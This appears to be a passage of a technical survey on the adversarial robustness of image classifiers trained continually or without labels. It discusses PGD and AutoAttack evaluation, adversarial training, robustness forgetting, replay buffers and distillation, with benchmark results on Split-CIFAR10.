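# Adversarial Robustness When Models Learn Continually or Without Labels

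## Adversarial training and what it assumes about data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to cause a machine-learning model to make a mistake. In images, the alteration can be too faint for a person to see. Researchers usually test this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences against such attacks, lists an ordinary classifier that recognises 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. Its accuracy drops to zero when an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 parts in 255.

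Adversarial training, the most successful defence so far, attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. Researchers developed it for models that learn once from a fixed, fully labelled dataset, and it relies on having both the data and the labels. Many models are trained without one of these. Some learn one task after another and lose access to earlier data, while others learn from large unlabelled collections and are only later given the task they will perform.

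### Attacks and the perturbation budget

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a precise statement of what the attacker may do. The usual one for images allows any perturbation $\delta$ in the set

$$\mathcal{S} = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

so the attacker may change every colour value in the image, but none by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 the customary budget is 8/255. Some studies limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead, and scores under the two rules are not comparable. The attacker normally has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a named attack and budget.

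Adversarial training may not protect a model against perturbations much larger than those used in training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier of handwritten digits to withstand changes in pixel values of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier also withstood smaller changes, but its accuracy fell sharply when the changes were slightly larger than 0.3.

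Nobody can try every perturbation, so most attacks follow gradients. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as a model with weights $\theta$ does worse on image $x$ with correct label $y$. Training lowers the loss by changing $\theta$; an attack raises it by changing $x$. The cheapest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the direction each time:

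$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ gives the effect of each colour value on the loss, the sign function keeps only whether to raise or lower that value, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ brings any value that differs from the original image by more than $\epsilon$ back within that limit. The number in a name such as PGD-20 is the number of steps.

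### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the defender chooses weights that keep the loss under that perturbation low, on average over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, PGD produces perturbed copies against the current model, and an ordinary weight update then lowers the loss on those copies. A seven-step attack therefore adds seven forward and backward passes to every update.

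PGD might stop at a poor local maximum and miss much worse perturbations. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The strength of the attack used in training matters a good deal. Networks trained against large FGSM perturbations learned to handle that narrow family of examples but showed no robustness to PGD.

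TRADES, a variant that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds a weighted penalty to the ordinary classification loss on the clean image. The penalty measures how much the model's output probabilities differ between the clean image and its perturbed copy. A larger weight puts more emphasis on robustness and less on clean accuracy.

### Why the choice of test attack matters

Robust accuracy measured with any one attack is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. An image counts as robust when the attack fails, either because no harmful perturbation exists or because the attack didn't find one. For example, the same CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

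Running PGD for longer does not always fix the problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to PGD's fixed step size and its usual cross-entropy loss. When a model assigns a probability of almost exactly 1 to the correct class, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's raw class scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of the model's decisions. One published defence kept 79.67% accuracy under an improved PGD that still used cross-entropy, but 40.22% under a wider set of attacks.

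Gradient masking is the general condition in which the local gradient does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes it as one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later breaks.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss that does not change when the class scores grow or shrink together. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so masked gradients do not stop it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

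Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. One defence fell from a reported 60.6% to 36.64%, another from 31.4% to zero. By contrast, RobustBench lists a model from Mądry and colleagues, which uses plain adversarial training, at 44.04%, close to the PGD-20 estimate. So PGD can give a fair estimate for a conventional adversarially trained network and a badly wrong one for something more unusual, and the PGD score alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

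AutoAttack can overstate robustness too, and it was proposed as a minimum test. The reported robust accuracy of a defence called k-Winners-Take-All was 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, and a longer run of two of its components reduced it to 7.40%.

### How robust supervised models have become

The scores below are from RobustBench, for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, or very nearly that for TRADES. WideResNet-94-16 has 94 layers at 16 times the standard width, and ResNet-18 has 18 layers at the standard width.

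| Model | Extra synthetic images | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | none | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| ResNet-18 with stronger data augmentation | none | 85.71 | 52.48 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million | 87.35 | 58.63 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |
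| The same WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 300 million | 93.60 | 75.28 |

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, treat the WideResNet-94-16 at 93.68% and 73.71% as the state of the art. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives first place to the version with MeanSparse, an operation that can be added to a trained network to damp small variations in its features. But RobustBench also records an attack adapted to MeanSparse, which lowers the modified model to 73.10%, slightly below the original's 73.71%.

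*DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, November 2026) reports a higher robust accuracy, 76.11%, with a far smaller network, a WideResNet-28-4, at 82.31% clean accuracy. The defence adds random noise to each input at test time, and it was evaluated with a variant of AutoAttack for randomised models that leaves out FAB and Square Attack, so the result can't be ranked against 73.71%. In the paper's own experiments, switching the noise off at test time cut robust accuracy to 37.38%, below the 46.99% of a plain TRADES network of the same width. Without a filtering step, accuracy also declined as the attack averaged its gradients over more draws of the noise. Both findings suggest that part of the score reflects how much computation it takes to estimate the gradients. Croce and Hein had earlier tested nine randomised defences and found seven of them at least ten points weaker than reported. For these reasons,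 73.71% remains the safer reference for now.

Making a model robust also lowers its clean accuracy. Bunzel found that robust models averaged 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 than undefended models of the same or a closely related architecture.

Most research on continual and self-supervised robustness uses networks about the size of ResNet-18, so 73.7% is the wrong figure to compare them with. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists such networks at 81 to 82% clean accuracy and 49 to 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, using methods published in 2020 and 2023. A robust accuracy near 50% is therefore a respectable result at this size, even before sequential tasks or missing labels make the problem harder.

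Lee and Chung offer a partial explanation of the effect of network size. For each of several architectures, they trained 60 robust models, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and counted the training images that all 60 misclassified under attack. Of the 50,000 training images, 5,217 met this condition for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. The larger network could learn to robustly classify many images that every copy of the smaller one misclassified.

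### What the recipe takes for granted

The min-max formula contains several assumptions about data that are easy to overlook when they all hold.

Averaging over $\mathcal{D}$ assumes that all the data is available at once, so any weight update can use examples from any class. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) observe in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* that most research on adversarial training has made this assumption. It fails in continual learning, because most or all of the earlier data is no longer available when a new task arrives. Losing that data is a serious problem for adversarial training, which needs a lot of it. The leading model in the table needed 300 million synthetic images in addition to the original 50,000.

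The label $y$ appears inside the maximum. PGD raises the loss by moving the image away from its correct class, so the image must be labeled. Self-supervised learning has no labels, so the attack must increase some other quantity. The penalty term in TRADES is one such quantity, since it compares two outputs of the same model without using the label.

The loss also compares the correct class with a list of alternatives that stays fixed throughout training. This assumption fails in continual learning when later tasks add new classes. The model may then have to correctly classify a cat image from the first task under perturbations that push it towards "truck", a class the model had not seen when it learned about cats.

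Finally, the formula minimises adversarial loss on the same task that the test will measure. Self-supervised learning removes this match too, because the model trains on an artificial task and its users choose the real one afterwards.

### Learning tasks in sequence

In continual learning, a model trains on tasks $1, 2, \ldots, T$ in order, each with its own data $\mathcal{D}_t$, and has little or no access to data from earlier tasks. A common benchmark, Split-CIFAR10, divides the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each. In the class-incremental form, the model must choose among all the classes it has seen. In the task-incremental form, it receives the task number along with each test image and chooses only between the two classes of that task.

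The central difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities because training on new data overwrites the weights that supported them. In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, Mi, Tang and colleagues report results for ordinary training without any attack. A network trained on all ten classes together reached 91.81% clean accuracy. The same kind of network, trained on the five tasks in sequence with no countermeasure, reached 66.84% in the task-incremental form and 19.66% in the class-incremental form, about what it would score if it recognised only the last two classes. The gap is so large that a continual-learning result is hard to interpret without knowing which form it refers to.

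A replay buffer reduces forgetting by storing a small set of earlier examples and mixing them into later training, a technique also called rehearsal or experience replay. In the experiments of Mi and colleagues, a buffer of 200 images raised class-incremental clean accuracy from 19.66% to 48.80%, and one of 5,120 images raised it to 83.34%. Other methods reduce forgetting without storing data, by penalising changes to important weights or keeping the new model's outputs close to the old model's.

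The simplest way to combine replay with adversarial training is to change where the images come from. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the buffer, training on task $t$ becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_t\cup\mathcal{M}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

With 200 stored images shared among eight earlier classes, each class keeps about 25 of its original 5,000 examples. Mi and colleagues' network reached 79.33% clean accuracy and 50.93% accuracy under PGD-20 when it trained adversarially on all ten classes at once, which is the practical upper limit for a continual learner in their set-up. Its accuracy under AutoAttack would probably be somewhat lower than under PGD-20.

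### Learning without labels

Self-supervised learning gets its training signal from the data itself. The model might fill in a hidden part of an image or predict how far the image has been rotated. In contrastive learning, it must tell whether two randomly cropped and recoloured views come from the same image. This trains an encoder, a network that turns an input into a vector of numbers, called features. An encoder does not predict classes, so it has no clean or robust accuracy until someone attaches a classifier.

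Linear probing and fine-tuning are two common ways to apply a trained encoder to a new task. A linear probe is a single linear layer trained on labelled examples while the encoder stays frozen, so its accuracy measures what the features already contain. Fine-tuning continues to train the encoder's weights on the new task, usually together with a new classifier. Either method can use clean or adversarial images. If a probe trained only on clean images withstands attack, the robustness must come largely from the encoder, whereas robustness after adversarial fine-tuning may come from the fine-tuning itself. In both cases, a proper test attacks the encoder and classifier together.

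Distillation trains one model (the student) to match the outputs or features of another (the teacher). In continual learning, an earlier version of the model can serve as the teacher, which helps the model retain some of what it learned. In self-supervised learning, a teacher can provide training targets for unlabelled images. Adversarial distillation trains the student to match the teacher's outputs even on perturbed inputs.

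A more robust teacher can produce less robust students. Lee and Chung distilled students from two teachers, using five methods with each. The teacher with 66.10% AutoAttack accuracy produced students that averaged 40.68%, while the teacher with 57.71% produced students that averaged 50.59%. The more robust teacher gave confident answers on images that its students could not learn to classify robustly, and Lee and Chung argue that the students matched this confidence by memorising noise. These students' robust accuracy on test images peaked partway through training and then fell by about seven points, a pattern known as robust overfitting.

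## Why learning new tasks erases robustness

An adversarially trained network can lose almost all of its resistance to attacks on its first task while it learns the next one. This loss of robust accuracy on earlier tasks is called robustness forgetting. *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (2024) reports that weight updates for new tasks easily destroyed the robustness that well-designed defences had built up. Simply adding a defence to an existing continual-learning method could also seriously weaken that method.

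A model without a defence has little robustness to lose when it learns new tasks. In *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2023) attacked seven continual-learning methods with FGSM, PGD and a third gradient-based attack. The attacks could make the models misclassify an image of any class, from an old task or the current one, as a chosen class from another task.

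### Measuring accuracy over a sequence of tasks

Let $a_i^t$ be a model's accuracy on task $i$, in per cent, after it has trained on task $t$. Two common measures for a sequence of $T$ tasks are final average accuracy (FAA) and forgetting:

$$\text{FAA}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}a_i^{T},\qquad \text{Forgetting}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{l<T}a_i^{l}-a_i^{T}\Big).$$

Final average accuracy is the mean accuracy across all tasks at the end of training, with each task weighted equally. Forgetting is the drop in accuracy on each earlier task from the model's best to its final value. Both metrics have a clean version, measured on unmodified test images, and a robust version, measured on attacked ones.

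Cho and colleagues use a third measure, robust backward transfer (R-BWT). If $r_i^t$ is accuracy under PGD, then

$$\text{R-BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(r_i^{T}-r_i^{i}\big).$$

R-BWT measures the change in robust accuracy on a task from immediately after the model learns it to the end of training, with losses counted as negative. If robust accuracy on a task falls from 80% to 30% over that period, the task contributes −50 points to R-BWT and at least 50 points to robust forgetting.

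Final average accuracy can look respectable even when a model has forgotten every earlier task. Cho and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on the five tasks of Split-CIFAR10, with no replay buffer, and tested it in the class-incremental setting. It finished with 18.98% clean accuracy and 16.30% accuracy under PGD-20. A model with 95% clean and 82% robust accuracy on the last task, and zero on the other four, would have nearly the same averages (19.0% and 16.4%), so the 16.30% does not necessarily reflect weak robustness across all ten classes. Cho and colleagues confirm that most of their baselines came close to this pattern. On Split-CIFAR100, which has ten tasks of ten classes each, nearly all the baselines dropped to zero accuracy on the first task as soon as they had learned another.

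The Split-CIFAR10 model had an R-BWT of −72.36. If its robust accuracy on the four earlier tasks ended at zero, it must have averaged about 72% just after the model learned each one. So adversarial training made the model robust on each task, and training on the next task then erased that robustness.

The average can also rank methods misleadingly. R-LwF-MC, one of the baselines, had a PGD accuracy of 15.85%, slightly below plain adversarial training, but it kept some ability on several tasks, while the plain model kept only one task. Its R-BWT was −34.05, less than half the drop under plain adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 40.24%.

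Forgetting has the opposite weakness, because a model that never became robust has nothing to lose. It needs to be read next to accuracy.

### What adversarial training costs a continual learner

Mi and colleagues ran the most detailed diagnostic experiments on this problem. They tested four replay methods, each with and without PGD adversarial training and with a buffer of either 200 or 5,120 images. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on Split-CIFAR10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and three random seeds. For comparison, they trained networks on the tasks in sequence with no countermeasure, and on all ten classes at once.

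The table gives their class-incremental results for experience replay, the simplest of the four methods. Robust figures are for PGD-20.

| Training | Stored images | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean forgetting | Robust accuracy (%) | Robust forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, ordinary | none | 19.66 | 96.39 | 5.17 | 33.31 |
| Sequential, adversarial | none | 19.34 | 91.93 | 15.65 | 69.71 |
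| Replay, ordinary | 200 | 48.80 | 60.00 | 0.27 | 12.60 |
| Replay, adversarial | 200 | 28.18 | 80.58 | 17.86 | 69.58 |
| Replay, ordinary | 5,120 | 83.34 | 15.35 | 0.08 | 13.65 |
| Replay, adversarial | 5,120 | 61.88 | 37.72 | 27.28 | 41.66 |
| All classes together, ordinary | – | 91.81 | – | 0.00 | – |
| All classes together, adversarial | – | 79.33 | – | 50.93 | – |

With 200 stored images, adding adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0.27% to 17.86% but cut clean accuracy from 48.80% to 28.18%. Adversarial training without stored images reached 15.65% robust accuracy, so the images added only about two points. They also made practically no difference to robust forgetting.

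A buffer of 5,120 images, about a tenth of the training set, did considerably better. Clean accuracy reached 61.88%, more than three quarters of what joint adversarial training achieved, but robust accuracy was 27.28%, a little over half of the joint figure. Preserving robustness seems to require more stored data than preserving clean accuracy.

Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy more for the continual learner than for the joint one. The drop was 12.5 points when all classes were available together, 20.6 points with the small buffer and 21.5 with the large one. Clean forgetting increased with all four replay methods, by about 8 to 19 points when averaged over the class-incremental and task-incremental forms. Sequential training with no countermeasure was the exception, probably because its clean forgetting was already above 90.

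Robust accuracy is higher in the task-incremental setting, but each task has two equally common classes, so a model that gave the same answer to every image in a task would score 50% under any attack. With adversarial training, replay scored below that level with a buffer of 200 images (44.30%) and above it with 5,120 (56.59%), compared with 74.63% for joint training.

In the paper's *Supplementary Materials*, a vision transformer trained with the small buffer reached 29.22% clean and 18.05% robust accuracy, almost the same as the ResNet-18, so the problem is not specific to one architecture. The choice of adversarial training method matters more. When TRADES replaced plain adversarial training, increasing the buffer from 200 to 5,120 images brought no clear benefit in the class-incremental form. Clean accuracy fell from 22.42% to 20.36%, while robust accuracy rose from 15.72% to 16.30%.

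### Attacks on new images push old classes down

Mi and colleagues trace the extra clean forgetting to the way an attack on a new image changes the training signal for old classes.

A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_j$ for each class $j$, and then converts the logits into probabilities $p_j$. For an image whose correct class is $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on the logits is

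$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=p_j \quad (j\neq y),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y}=p_y-1.$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so it lowers the logit of every wrong class in proportion to the probability the model currently gives that class.

Suppose a network learned cats in an earlier task and is now learning trucks. On a clean truck image, it gives "truck" a probability of 0.90 and "cat" 0.05. The gradient on the cat logit is 0.05, so the update lowers that logit only slightly. PGD then perturbs the image to push the network toward a wrong answer, and the probabilities become 0.50 for "truck" and 0.40 for "cat". The gradient on the cat logit is now 0.40, so the same training step pushes that logit down eight times as hard.

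The damage extends beyond this image because all images share the weights that produce the cat logit. In the last layer, the update subtracts a multiple of the truck's feature vector from the weights for "cat", and that multiple is again proportional to 0.40. Any later image with similar features, including a photograph of a cat, will receive a lower cat score.

Early in a new task, attacks are likely to push new examples toward old classes. The network has had little training on trucks and still tends to classify them as old classes, so an attack can often raise the loss most easily by strengthening one of those errors. Cho and colleagues independently describe the same effect.

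Attacks on stored images have the opposite effect and protect the old class. The attack raises the truck probability on a stored cat image, so training lowers it. In a 2023 preprint by Mi and colleagues, adversarial training on only the stored images reduced forgetting on clean images, while adversarial training on all images accelerated it. They attribute the difference to the small number of stored images.

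Direct measurements only partly support this account. Mi and colleagues found that adversarial images consistently produced larger gradients at the classification layer than clean images did, but those gradients include the larger correction to the true class as well as the push on old classes. Their remedy, which adjusts the logits to weaken the push, provides better evidence because it greatly reduces forgetting.

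If the explanation is right, the harm comes from attacking new images during training, and robustness itself need not cause forgetting. Two other findings are compatible with this. *The Importance of Robust Features in Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Khan, Bouaynaya and Rasool, 2023) trained models on a version of the data that emphasised robust features, the patterns in an image that remain useful under attack. These models forgot earlier tasks less than models trained on the standard data. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), on continual fine-tuning of language models, found no simple trade-off between standard and robust performance. In most cases its additions improved robustness and kept standard performance competitive or improved it.

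### Small buffers bias the attacks used in training

Adversarial training also becomes less effective when few old images remain. The network has to learn the boundary between cats and trucks from about 25 stored cat images and thousands of truck images, and it can fit those 25 very closely. PGD then finds the directions in which these 25 images are vulnerable, and training makes the network resistant in those directions, but other cat images may be vulnerable in different ones.

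Replay can repeat the images in a small buffer far more often than new images. Mi and colleagues trained for 50 passes over the 10,000 images in each task. If every batch of new images were paired with an equal number of stored images, each image in a 200-image buffer would appear about 2,500 times per task, compared with 50 times for a new image. In a buffer of 5,120 images, each would appear about 100 times.

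Mi and colleagues looked for the bias by comparing the gradient directions of a continual learner with those of a robust network trained on all classes together. The directions differed substantially, though less with a larger buffer. This fits the explanation, but the comparison lacks a control. Two jointly trained networks with different random seeds would also differ to some extent, and without measuring that difference, it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the buffer.

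Mi and colleagues call the effect "gradient obfuscation" and, more specifically, "shattered gradients". The terms come from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). There, obfuscated gradients are a kind of gradient masking, and shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for example because part of the defence cannot be differentiated. The three researchers found that seven of the nine defences they examined from a 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients.

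Obfuscated gradients make a test attack fail, so the test overestimates the model's robustness. In a continual learner, the biased gradients instead cause the model to learn less from the attacks it trains on, which leaves it less robust.

If these learners obfuscated gradients in the original sense, AutoAttack should find many adversarial examples that PGD misses, but it finds few. With plain adversarial training, replay with 200 images scored 17.86% under PGD-20 and 16.94% under AutoAttack, and replay with 5,120 images scored 27.28% and 26.69%. Croce and Hein compared AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD with the full AutoAttack. They found a gap of 0.7 points for the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, and 13.6 points for a 2020 defence with an inflated reported score. The continual learners' gaps of 0.9 and 0.6 points are clearly similar to the gap for Mądry's model,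 even though PGD-20 is a weaker attack than the version of PGD that Croce and Hein used.

One result in the *Supplementary Materials* suggests gradient obfuscation. Mi and colleagues tested the TRADES learners with RayS, an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels. Athalye and colleagues list it as a warning sign when an attack without access to gradients does better than one with full access. With 200 stored images from Split-CIFAR10, the "defense success rate" under RayS was 7.55%, well below the 15.53% accuracy under AutoAttack. The RayS figure was also slightly lower in both Split-CIFAR100 settings, but higher for Split-CIFAR10 with 5,120 images, at 17.90% against 16.18%. The comparison is uncertain because a defence success rate may not be quite the same quantity as accuracy, but it leaves some doubt about whether TRADES learners with small buffers obfuscate gradients. For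 plain adversarial training, "biased training attacks" describes the evidence better than "gradient obfuscation".

### The loss surface around old inputs changes

A robust model tends to have a flat loss surface around its inputs, which means that small changes to an image have little effect on the loss. Cho and colleagues argue that learning new tasks destroys this flatness around old images. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the output of a network $f$ is approximately

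$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H(x)\,\delta.$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the slope of the output at the image $x$, and the Hessian $H(x)$ is the matrix describing how that slope changes near $x$. When both are small, a small perturbation cannot change the output much.

Cho and colleagues define gradient forgetting (GF) and Hessian forgetting (HF) by comparing the final network $f_T$ with the network $f_i$ that had just learned task $i$:

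$$\text{GF}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla f_T(x)-\nabla f_i(x)\big\|_2,\qquad \text{HF}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|H_T(x)-H_i(x)\big\|_F.$$

The averages are over test images from task $i$, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The table gives both measures for ten baselines trained without a buffer, along with their R-BWT on Split-CIFAR10.

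| Baseline | GF, CIFAR10 | HF, CIFAR10 | GF, CIFAR100 | HF, CIFAR100 | R-BWT, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 1.641 | 2.184 | 1.832 | 2.475 | −72.36 |
| TRADES | 1.648 | 2.167 | 1.751 | 2.340 | −70.45 |
| MART, which gives more weight to uncertain images | 1.603 | 2.409 | 1.732 | 2.421 | −73.53 |
| I-ARD, adversarial distillation | 1.802 | 2.190 | 1.925 | 2.110 | −72.81 |
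| I-RSLAD, adversarial distillation | 1.808 | 2.195 | 1.888 | 2.051 | −71.80 |
| I-AdaAD, adversarial distillation | 1.827 | 2.114 | 1.842 | 1.950 | −71.90 |
| R-LwF, distillation on clean images | 1.553 | 2.003 | 1.731 | 2.256 | −72.66 |
| R-LwF-MC, the same with a separate loss for new classes | 0.994 | 1.204 | 0.895 | 1.052 | −34.05 |
| R-EWC-on, weight penalty | 1.834 | 2.841 | 1.745 | 2.629 | −58.98 |
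| R-SI, weight penalty | 1.578 | 2.119 | 1.773 | 2.342 | −67.78 |

R-LwF-MC changed the surface least and also lost the least robustness, as the hypothesis predicts. R-EWC-on fits less well, because it has the highest values on Split-CIFAR10 but the second-smallest loss of robustness. This may be partly because it had less robustness to lose, since its final PGD accuracy was only 8.47%.

GF and HF measure how much the loss surface changed, so a surface that became flatter would also produce high values. Cho and colleagues plot the loss around inputs for two methods, and it becomes less flat for one of them. High values may also partly be a symptom of forgetting, because a network that no longer recognises cats will have different gradients around cat images, whatever caused it to forget. Cho and colleagues present the link to lost robustness as a hypothesis. Their method, which preserves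 the difference between a network's outputs on clean and attacked inputs, had the lowest GF and HF and forgot less, which gives the hypothesis some experimental support.

There is a separate question of why updates for a new task do so much damage to an old one. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, studied it for ordinary forgetting, using the loss surface over the network's weights instead of its inputs. If the old task has been learned well, a weight update $\Delta\theta$ raises its loss by roughly

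$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H_1\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $H_1$ is the Hessian of the old task's loss with respect to the weights. Most directions in weight space have almost no curvature, so a random update of the same size would do very little harm.

Updates for new tasks were far from random. Nearly 10% of the update, measured by squared length, lay in the 0.06% of directions where the old loss curved most sharply. This alignment increased forgetting about a thousandfold. The alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so task similarity cannot fully explain it.

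Peng and colleagues attribute the alignment to the weights carried over from the old task. After training, a deep network's weight matrices act strongly in only a few directions. Both the sharp directions of the old loss and the gradients of the new task pass through these matrices, which confines them to much the same small subspace. In their analysis of simplified linear networks, the effect grew with depth. Robust accuracy depends on the same weights, so it is probably vulnerable to the same damage, but these experiments measured only clean performance.

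### Distilling the old model conflicts with learning the new task

Adversarial distillation, with the previous network $f_{t-1}$ as the teacher, is an obvious candidate for preserving robustness. Cho and colleagues tested it with losses of the form

$$L\big(f_t(x+\delta),\,y\big)+\beta\,D\big([f_t(x+\delta)]_{\text{old}},\,f_{t-1}(x)\big).$$

The first term trains the new network to classify attacked images from the current task. The second, with weight $\beta$, keeps its outputs for the old classes close to those of the old network.

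On a truck image, the classification and distillation terms can push the same logit in opposite directions. The old network has no truck class and might classify the image as a cat. The attack also raises the new network's cat logit. The classification term then pushes that logit down hard, while the distillation term keeps it near the old network's value. This conflict also occurs in ordinary continual learning, but the attack makes it worse.

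Without a buffer, adversarial distillation made almost no difference. Its three versions reached 16.10% to 16.33% PGD accuracy on Split-CIFAR10, compared with 16.30% for plain adversarial training. All three had an R-BWT of about −72.

Comparing R-LwF with R-LwF-MC tests the explanation more closely. Both distil the old network's outputs on clean images. R-LwF's classification loss covers all classes, so attacked new images push the old classes' logits down, whereas R-LwF-MC's loss for new images affects only the new classes' outputs. This change improved R-BWT from −72.66 to −34.05 and clean accuracy from 18.98% to 40.24%. But PGD accuracy stayed at about 16%, so removing the conflict preserved more of the earlier tasks without raising average robustness.

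Cho and colleagues conclude that naive adversarial distillation reduces overall performance, but their results with a buffer of 2,000 images are mixed. On Split-CIFAR10, the three distillation methods reached 26.99% to 27.98% PGD accuracy, compared with 24.34% for plain adversarial training. They also did slightly better on Split-CIFAR100. On Split-SVHN, a sequence of tasks made from photographs of house numbers, they did worse, at 19.17% to 20.89% compared with 22.54%. When some old images are available, the conflict doesn't always cancel the benefit of distillation.

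### Each task has too little data

Splitting a dataset into tasks leaves less data for adversarial training at any one time. Split-CIFAR10 has 10,000 training images per task instead of 50,000, and Split-CIFAR100 has 5,000.

The network lacks images of old and new classes together, from which it could learn a robust boundary between them. The number of images in the current task is probably not the main difficulty, since a robust accuracy of about 82% on the last two classes of Split-CIFAR10 suggests that 10,000 images are enough to learn that task robustly on its own.

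A buffer keeps some images from old classes, but far fewer per class than the new task supplies. *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (2023) identifies this severe imbalance as the central challenge. During the last task of Split-CIFAR10, even a buffer of 5,120 images holds only about 640 for each old class, compared with 5,000 for each new class.

Robust accuracy rises as the buffer grows. Cho and colleagues found that plain adversarial training on Split-CIFAR10 reached 16.30% accuracy under PGD with no buffer, 19.80% with a buffer of 500 images and 24.34% with 2,000. Mi and colleagues obtained 27.28% with 5,120 images, which continues the trend, though their training settings differed.

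Stronger data augmentation, which creates varied copies of existing images, cannot replace the missing classes. When Cho and colleagues added it to adversarial training without a buffer, PGD accuracy rose from 16.30% to 16.42%. The augmentation added four points when they combined it with techniques that already preserved earlier tasks.

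## Keeping robustness with stored examples and earlier models

When a new task begins, a continual learner can keep some training images from earlier tasks and a copy of the network from before the new training. Plain replay uses the images and ordinary distillation uses the old network, but adding adversarial training to either one does not preserve much robustness. Later methods therefore change which images the learner keeps, where it finds similar ones, and how far an attack on a new image can lower the scores of old classes.

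### Finding substitutes for discarded images

*Queried Unlabeled Data Improves and Robustifies Class-Incremental Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces RCIL-QUD, a method that keeps a few labelled images and uses them to search a large unlabelled collection. It stores 100 images per class on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100. When a new task arrives, the method uses the network to convert each stored image into a feature vector, then retrieves its nearest neighbours among the unlabelled images. By default, the search returns 5,000 images per old class on CIFAR-10 and 500 on CIFAR-100, about as many as each class had originally.

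The old network $f_{t-1}$ takes the place of the missing labels. For each unlabelled image $x$, the new network $f_t$ must give the same output under attack as the old network gave on the clean image, so training minimises

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} D\big(f_t(x+\delta),\,f_{t-1}(x)\big).$$

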